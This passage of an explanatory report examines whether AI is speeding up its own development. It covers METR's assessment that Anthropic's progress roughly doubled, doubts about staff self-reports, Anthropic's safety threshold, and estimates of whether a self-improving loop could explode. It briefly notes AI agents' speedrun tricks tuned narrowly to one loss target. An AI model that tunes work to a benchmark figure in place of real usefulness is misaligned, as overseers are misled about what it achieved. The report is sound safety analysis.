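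However, humans invented Muon, and the agents' speedrun discoveries look less promising. Freezing part of a model just before its loss reaches 3.28 is useless to a developer with a different target. The maintainer thought the agents' changes were less useful for other models than typical human contributions, and Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods found this way would work at scale. METR also cites earlier research finding that the largest efficiency gains come from innovations that help more as models grow. A search that scores every idea on a small model could reject these innovations, which need large experiments to test properly.

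Clark describes a case in which Anthropic's agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's supervision. The agents beat the method that the company's researchers had designed, but their improvement had not yet worked on a production model.

A gain speeds up the next round of research only if it reaches the models that do the research. OpenAI came closer to this in July 2026, when it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's technical account of the models, doesn't mention this contribution. Luna is also cheaper but weaker than Sol, so Sol's work did not produce a better researcher. In Prime Intellect's test, Luna closed 26 percent of the gap to the human record, while Sol closed 36 percent.

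## Anthropic in 2026: measuring whether AI speeds up its own development

METR tried to measure directly whether Anthropic was improving its best models faster, which experiments on small models can't show. In an assessment published on November 5, 2026, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the difference. No outside group had previously had this much access to an AI company's research data. But the estimate is imprecise, and readers can't check most of the evidence behind it.

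### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyze the data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that the data included measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

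*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from Anthropic's own scores and neither requested nor received access to the company's unreleased models. METR also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees. Release dates can mislead, because a company may use a model for months before the public gets it. If that delay shrinks from six months to two, progress seems to speed up even though the research has not. Dating models by internal availability avoids this problem.

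### How test scores become a rate of progress

To measure a rate of progress, METR needed a scale that works for both old and new models. A single benchmark would not work, because old models fail nearly every question and new ones answer nearly all of them. METR therefore used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index gives each model a number for ability and each benchmark a number for difficulty. An S-shaped curve converts the gap between the two into an expected score, and a computer finds the numbers that best predict the actual results.

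On a standard curve of this kind, one unit of ability raises a model's benchmark score from 50 to 73 percent, the next unit raises it to 88, and the one after to 95. A rise from 95 to 98 percent therefore reflects about as much added ability as a rise from 50 to 72. Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks, so getting a few more questions right or wrong can noticeably change the estimated ability of its newest models.

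METR then estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and METR's other choices matter at least as much. Under different assumptions about how difficulty varies among tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

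When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was. It also suggested that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 could be the misleading figure.

METR based its overall judgment of "about twice as fast" partly on evidence it could not publish. Most but not all of the team agreed with that judgment, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

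### A steeper trend or a single jump

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, a model much stronger than its predecessors. Mowshowitz concedes that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. A feedback loop, unlike a single jump, should keep making progress faster. The newer unreleased models continued the steeper trend, which is evidence against a jump alone. Adding the newest internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7, published with an earlier model, to about 1.9.

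The data could also fit a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph under several assumptions. With a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use Mythos and their work time to reach a new model, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic's progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice that rate.

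| Analysis | Recent rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, a jump and then a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same with a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

All of these figures are above 1, so the evidence that Anthropic sped up is much stronger than the evidence that it doubled its pace.

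The index also leaves out much of what people want from AI, because it covers well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that one of METR's own caveats is that progress may have accelerated only on such tasks and not on "messy" ones. The agents that failed to write a publishable paper in six days had trouble with this kind of messy work.

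### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but described this as a subjective judgment with substantial uncertainty. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have reached only about 1.2 times its starting level without AI. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the share.

METR confidently ruled out the obvious rival explanation, that training compute had started growing faster. Models trained with more compute usually perform better, but its growth had not sped up.

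Hiring was harder to rule out. Of the eleven researchers METR quoted, dprkay counts two who mentioned it, one of whom called it probably the biggest factor. Another researcher favored an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it. But one researcher recalled that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up. Now that AI writes the code, they try far more ideas. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, though an interview can't show how much it contributed.

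METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later. Its reasons for the second claim are redacted, so the 80 percent figure is the hardest of METR's main results to check.

One explanation that fits the timing particularly well is a delayed gain from reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed at about that time, when coding agents were too weak to explain it, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests it may be the same effect arriving later. If AI assistance had doubled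 the pace again on top of the gain from reasoning models, progress at the frontier should now be four times as fast as the original trend, and it is not.

Epoch AI also found that an earlier acceleration across the industry coincided with reasoning models, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. Industry-wide growth can also accelerate when no individual company's does, as Todd shows with revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, total growth speeds up even if neither company's does. METR avoided this problem by studying one company, but a slow period in that company's history can exaggerate a later acceleration. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was 20 percent slower than normal, an apparent 1.9-fold acceleration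 would be about 1.5-fold relative to its normal pace.

METR already allows for some of this by attributing much of the late-2025 change to causes other than AI. The main disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then. If the cause was a new training method, the faster pace could last even if AI's contribution did not grow. If Anthropic's pace clearly increased again with no new training method to explain it, that increase would be much harder to attribute to late adoption of reasoning models.

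### Eight times the code and twice the progress

Anthropic has published much larger numbers than METR's. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and in the second quarter its engineers each contributed about eight times as much code as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. In informal polls in October, staff estimated that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. These figures measure code output and individual speed rather than the overall rate of progress, so they are compatible with that rate having doubled.

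The share of code written by Claude doesn't measure how much faster the work went. If people kept writing as much as before and Claude wrote the other 80 percent, the company would produce five times as much code. If Claude only replaced code that people would have written anyway, the share could be 80 percent with no increase in output. The share also can't go above 100 percent, so it will stop rising even if AI continues to speed up the work.

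The eightfold increase in lines of code measures output, but Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Research also depends on choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If code and everything else matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of code times the square root of the rest. An eightfold increase in code alone would then raise research output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, provided the extra code is as useful as the old code. That is closer to METR's figure.

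Claude can also do more of the work alone. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic put Claude's success rate on the hardest and least-specified coding tasks at 76 percent in May 2026, up from 26 percent six months earlier. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

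The twelvefold figure needs more explanation. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or read the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress would require speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. The argument goes like this:

1. Progress comes from two sources, more training compute and better methods. Training compute did not start growing faster, so better methods have to supply the whole acceleration. If the two sources originally contributed equally, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If methods originally contributed twice as much as compute, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this to between two and three times, since the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
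2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labor, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, staying at the new pace takes still more labor, perhaps ten times the original amount.

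Tenfold labor here means every researcher does everything ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way.

Cotra notes that ten is surprisingly close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the calculation depends heavily on its starting estimate. If progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the first two steps would give only about a threefold increase in labor. The calculation shows that a twelvefold individual speed-up and a doubled pace of progress can both be true, but not that either one is.

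### Why self-reports are a poor guide

METR has good reason to be suspicious of such polls. In early 2025 it ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

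METR (2026) reported in February that newer models had probably reversed the slowdown, but it could no longer measure the effect reliably with the same kind of trial. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who refused were probably the ones who gained most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers were running several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long any one task had taken.

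The 2025 result is therefore out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, but it still shows how badly people can judge their own speed. The developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would bring the twelvefold estimate down to about eight. Nobody knows whether the error is the same for Anthropic's researchers, who use much stronger models and may be comparing their work with a job that no longer exists. The polls were also informal, with staff voting by emoji on the messaging service Slack, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

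Anthropic's earlier surveys raised similar doubts. A forum discussion started by wunan cites a median estimated productivity gain of twofold among the company's heaviest AI users, with a mean above threefold, and some commenters thought these numbers were inflated. A later figure was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic valued its AI as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. The post's author considered a gain that large very unlikely at the time.

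Anthropic used a staff survey in its February risk report to help argue that its risks were low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small and its questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that the argument didn't account for how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely.

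### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has to decide whether it has crossed its safety policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, crossing the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from compute or other inputs.

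In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer captured further improvement. Brinsa writes that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

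In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public description of this as "less than two" was literally accurate, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless with this much uncertainty, and METR argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

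In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment a few days later and concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

That conclusion is reasonable but not certain, for two reasons. First, METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest rate the company had sustained. If Anthropic once progressed faster than that average for long enough, the threshold is higher than METR's comparison implies. Second, the conclusion depends on how AI's contribution is counted. If the pace would have been 1.2 times the old rate without AI, then AI alone multiplied it by about 1.7. That would meet a rule requiring progress to double mainly because of AI, but not one requiring AI by itself to double it. According to Benzinga,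 the August statement compared Anthropic's research with how fast it would go without AI, which is closer to the second rule.

### Redactions and the coming share sale

Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could point out where a redaction affected its conclusions but could not describe the redacted material. It acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

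Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but thought it hard to tell by how much. His reply is somewhat convincing, because every competitor would value a list of the methods behind a doubled pace. It is less convincing for a summary figure such as AI's estimated share of the speed-up at each stage of training, which METR also didn't publish.

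The acceleration has some public support despite the redactions. Anyone can plot Anthropic's public models on Epoch AI's index, and nostalgebraist sees the late-2025 change there without any internal data. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration has no such support, so the redactions weaken it more.

Another objection is that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may pay more for a company whose progress is accelerating. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's published figures about its own code were unaudited and appeared days after it filed to go public. One member of METR's team also discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

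There are several reasons to doubt that the share sale explains METR's result. METR took no payment and controlled its methods and conclusions. Its staff had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Where Anthropic's public statements can be compared with METR's findings, the company had claimed less acceleration than METR found. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also calling for the industry to slow down. A company can have reasons to exaggerate its progress to investors and to understate it in a safety report, so neither kind of statement can replace outside measurement.

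Outside measurement was limited here too. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems, but still considers the main finding significant. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the unredacted evidence.

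### What a doubling implies about the loop

If METR is right about the cause, a doubled pace shows that AI's contribution to research has become large, but not that the loop can keep accelerating progress on its own. Suppose each improvement makes possible another half its size. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which adds up to 2. Progress would then be twice as fast as without the loop, but it would stay at that speed.

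The same calculation works for other strengths. If each improvement brings another *f* times its size, and *f* is below 1, the loop eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − *f*). By Cotra's reasoning, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, which corresponds to *f* between 0.6 and 0.67. Before METR's report, Cunningham and colleagues estimated *f* at about 0.56, which would make methods improve about 2.3 times as fast. METR's result therefore roughly fits a loop that speeds up progress considerably but falls well short of sustaining itself.

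A factor of 2 also fits a loop that has passed the threshold, because accelerating progress has to reach 2 before it reaches higher factors. One year of data, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is too little to tell the two kinds of loop apart.

Even for progress to stay at twice its old pace, AI's contribution would have to keep growing. Ideas get harder to find, so a fixed amount of help from AI would gradually lose its effect. If AI made researchers ten times as fast and never helped them more than that, progress would drift back toward the pace set by growth in staff and compute.

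In *Updates from METR report*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson (2026) considers what METR's findings imply for each of three stages of the loop, which are much like the three numbers in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. In the first stage, more capable AI provides more research labor. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than before, because the labor seems to have grown a great deal while the index rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress.

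In the second stage, extra labor has to increase total research effort even when compute for experiments is limited. Davidson changed his mind only slightly about this stage. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labor is nearly useless without extra compute. But compute could still cap the acceleration at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. METR foresaw no significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident. Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific potential bottlenecks.

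The third stage is how much progress a given amount of research effort produces. If causes other than AI drove part of the acceleration in late 2025, as METR thinks, progress may have become easier to make, which would strengthen this stage a little. The first and third stages are alternative explanations for the faster progress. Someone who doubts that AI provided much extra labor has to attribute it to higher returns to research or to faster growth in something else, such as hiring or compute for experiments.

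Davidson concludes that an explosion has become moderately more likely, but that the evidence is not overwhelming and "could still go either way". Others shortened their forecasts far more sharply. Davidson asks whether the self-improvement loop would accelerate with compute held fixed, but no AI company has tested this. Anthropic's compute grew throughout the period METR studied, so its record can't show how much of the faster pace would remain without new chips.

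## Whether new ideas become too hard to find: the record of software progress

Anthropic's record covers only a few years. Estimates of r, the returns to research, use longer records, which in some fields go back decades. They compare how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Most of the central estimates are above 1, high enough for a fully automated loop to accelerate. But the estimates are rough, and some of the improvement attributed to researchers may have come from growing compute.

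### Dividing one growth rate by another

To estimate r, researchers pick a fixed result, such as a certain score on an image-recognition test, and look up how much compute it took to reach that result in different years. The rate at which the required compute fell gives the growth rate of software efficiency. They then estimate how fast research effort grew, usually by counting researchers or papers. When effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time, its cumulative total grows at the same rate, so r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

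Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought paper with the toy model, estimate how much the efficiency of algorithms of all kinds rises with each doubling of research effort. On problems with large datasets, the typical family of algorithms became 28 percent more efficient each year, doubling every 2.8 years. They approximate research effort by the number of American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which grew by about 7 percent a year, doubling every ten years. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about 3.6 doublings of efficiency. Eth and Davidson divide 28 by 7 and get 4, but the difference hardly matters with data this crude.

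For narrower fields they use estimates by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of practice needed | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimization | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to modern AI. Their estimates of r for it range from 0.8 (5th percentile) to 2.4 (95th percentile), and the central estimate depends on how efficiency is measured. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled about every 9 months. OpenAI found that the compute needed to match one 2012 model fell 44-fold by 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. With the same growth in research effort, the slower rate would lower r from 1.4, which is above the threshold, to about 0.8, which is below it.

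These estimates mostly leave out post-training and new abilities. Eth and Davidson think each omission could account for up to another factor of two, and put r for AI software at 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because a loop running on fixed hardware would lack the growing compute that past researchers had. These adjustments are educated guesses, and they affect the final estimate as much as the data do.

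### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of people publishing in each field. Their central values ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals were 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, so only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

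Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculated what such values would mean once AI does all the research:

1. Averaged over the three fields, λ (the effect of adding researchers) is 1.40 and β (how fast ideas get harder to find) is 1.01, which makes r about 1.4.
2. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1.01 − 1.40), or 76 percent, as long as the one before.
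3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace.
4. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The timing depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their monthly output, which is the opposite of crowding. If r stayed the same, reaching ten times the pace would take about 23 months at λ = 1 and about 44 months at λ = 0.5. All of these times would be shorter if the calculation included the jump in the research workforce that Forethought expects at full automation.

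Chan and colleagues assume that r stays constant and that neither compute nor data limits the research. Eth and Davidson are among the co-authors, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's argument. It is best read as showing what the historical estimates would imply if they continued to hold.

### Chips, corn and cancer

Other fields have a longer record of research getting harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) defined each field's research productivity as the growth of its output divided by its research effort. They usually measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers.

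Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Corn yields grew at a roughly steady rate while research on better seed rose 23-fold. Drug companies increased their research ninefold between 1970 and 2014, and the number of new drugs approved per unit of research fell by a factor of five. Breast cancer research saved around 16 years of life per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial in the mid-1980s, but less than one year by 2006. For the whole American economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s.

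Research productivity didn't always decline steadily. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then less productive. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find before they get harder.

Research productivity falls whenever each doubling takes more work than the last. That happens even in a loop that accelerates, so falling productivity does not mean that r is below 1. The value of r depends on how much improvement the extra work produced. Bloom and colleagues estimate β for each field, and with no crowding (λ = 1), r is 1/β.

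| Field | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 |
| Publicly traded firms, by several measures | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Whole American economy | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Wheat | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Corn | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

Chips have the highest returns in the table. Their research productivity fell quickly because companies kept increasing their research, but chips improved so much that r was still about 5. Forethought's estimates for computing hardware are similar, at 5 to 7, which makes a value of 1 to 4 for software look less extraordinary. However, this comparison somewhat favors software, because spending on chip research pays for equipment as well as people, and r would be lower if only the labor had grown.

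Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the economists' work, objects that exponential growth is a strange standard. Chips are tens of millions of times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that doubling the density again takes many more people. That is a fair complaint about the word "harder". But doublings are the right unit for self-improving AI, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

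Existing estimates put AI software somewhere between chips, where the loop would accelerate easily, and corn, where it would fade at once. But people tend to estimate r in fields that became important because they improved quickly, which creates a selection bias. In the study behind Forethought's 28 percent figure, close to half of the algorithm families had barely improved. Supporters can reply that the question is about AI software in particular, so its own record should count for more than that of an average field. This is right as long as AI keeps using similar methods, but that record is less informative if further progress requires a different kind of system.

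### Two changes that grew with scale

The most serious challenge to the software estimates concerns where the gains came from. Ho and colleagues had estimated that language models needed about 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to trace that gain to particular ideas.

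They started with a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the components improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM (the leading type of language model before the transformer), improved efficiency only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but their effects partly overlapped.

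They then trained models of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to the compute used for notable models in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold |
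| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| Combined | about 3,360-fold |

Counted in doublings, the first two changes account for 88 percent of the combined gain, and both help more at larger scale. The 22,000-fold estimate is still 6.5 times the total. The difference could come from better data, many small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues didn't include, or an error in the extrapolation. For a small model, software progress over the same period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

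This matters for r because growing compute can be mistaken for new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute and changes nothing else. Its efficiency seems to rise by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against a slightly simpler transformer, because it is always exactly twice as efficient as that model. If research effort grew by 40 percent a year, someone using the LSTM as the baseline would calculate an r of about 1.5, even though the researchers had found nothing new. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this confusion would make existing estimates of r too high.

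If compute were fixed, a discovery as good as the transformer would still bring a large gain, but all at once. Its value would not keep growing for years, as the transformer's did while developers bought more chips. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to find such ideas repeatedly, and there were only two in the period Gundlach and colleagues studied.

In *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thinks this result makes an explosion from software alone unlikely, or at least slow. Another replies that if two changes produced nearly all the progress, nobody knows what a third would do. Two examples are too few to show how often such changes occur, or whether a large AI workforce could find them sooner. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives another reason to doubt an explosion from software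 alone. In it, a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test, so similar advances may be hard to find on fixed hardware.

The extrapolation is also fragile. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Ho, notes that it extends results from tiny experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The largest transformer Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights. They concede that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, and they ran no experiments on training data or post-training.

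### Better data instead of better algorithms

Better training data may explain much of the progress that the two scale-dependent changes do not. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, but bases this on experience rather than detailed evidence. Ho finds the argument plausible. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models' designs are not that different. Over the same years, developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and examples written by other models.

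Ho also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than ideas that depend on scale do. If better data is the cause, a software explosion is more plausible, because AI researchers might be able to keep improving data on the same chips.

Some gains from data partly reflect compute that was left out of the count. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed for an existing ability but doesn't produce a new one. Companies also spend billions of dollars on data, and a count of published researchers leaves out most of that work. If spending on data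 grew faster than the number of researchers, true research effort grew faster than the estimates assume, and r is lower than they suggest.

### Errors in both growth rates

Even the basic rate of software progress is poorly known. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 6 to 8 months. Ho's longer list varies much more. Its central estimates range from threefold to twentyfold a year, and the uncertainty ranges extend from 1.1-fold to about 300-fold.

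There are two main ways to make these estimates, and both have problems. One is to find models of similar ability and see how quickly their training compute fell, but there are usually only a few to compare. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and it performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to an implausible 244-million-fold gain in a year. The other way is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* tried dozens of such statistical models and found a wide range of answers. It assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make its estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

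Ho's best guess is that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Earlier estimates of r assumed about threefold, and using tenfold instead would roughly double r, as it does in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Ho thinks this correction makes an explosion more likely, but that the estimates were also too high, by an unknown amount, because they ignored the role of compute. On balance, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before studying the question, but does not rule it out.

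Research effort is no easier to measure. Chan and colleagues explain that a narrow definition of a field leaves out discoveries borrowed from its neighbors, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. Either mistake distorts r if the number of people wrongly left out or included grew at a different rate from the rest. The estimates are also based on the compute needed to train a model, but the loop depends on the size of the AI workforce, which depends on the compute needed to run a model.

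Some corrections could raise r. Chan and colleagues argue that a more capable AI could be worth more than any number of copies of a mediocre one, just as a crowd of average researchers may not be able to replace a brilliant one. In that case, improving the models would add more to the research effort than a count of AI workers suggests. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured the effect.

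### How long r could stay above 1

Even an accurate estimate of past r may not hold in the future, because r must fall below 1 as software nears the limits of what the chips can do. Eth and Davidson think those limits are far off, partly because they expect developers to train the first fully automated researchers with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while growing up. That should leave plenty of room to learn more efficiently. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation, which equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace of about tenfold a year.

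A simple calculation shows how much the distance matters. Suppose r starts at 1.4 and falls by the same amount with every tenfold improvement until it reaches zero at the limit. Progress speeds up until r reaches 1, then starts to slow. With λ held at Chan and colleagues' value of 1.40, the results are:

| Total improvement possible | Improvement by the time r reaches 1 | Fastest pace, compared with the start |
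|---|---|---|
| 6 orders of magnitude | about 50-fold | 2.4 times |
| 10 orders of magnitude | about 700-fold | 4.3 times |
| 16 orders of magnitude | about 37,000-fold | 10 times |

On these assumptions, progress reaches ten times its starting pace only at the most generous limit. The returns might instead drop early, or they might stay high for most of the way and then collapse, which would allow a much larger acceleration. Eth and Davidson think an explosion is more likely if AI takes over the research soon, because the returns will have had less time to fall.

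## Whether computing power and waiting time hold research back

Estimates of r are based mostly on the number of researchers, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A fully automated loop on fixed hardware would gain many more researchers but no more chips. If testing is the bottleneck, the new researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. People may also still have to do some of the work, and a large training run takes months regardless of the number of researchers. Any of these constraints could slow the loop even if r is well above 1.

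### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, as gas and electricity do in heating a house. They are complements when each needs the other. For example, a taxi company with nine cars gains nothing by adding a tenth driver to the same shift.

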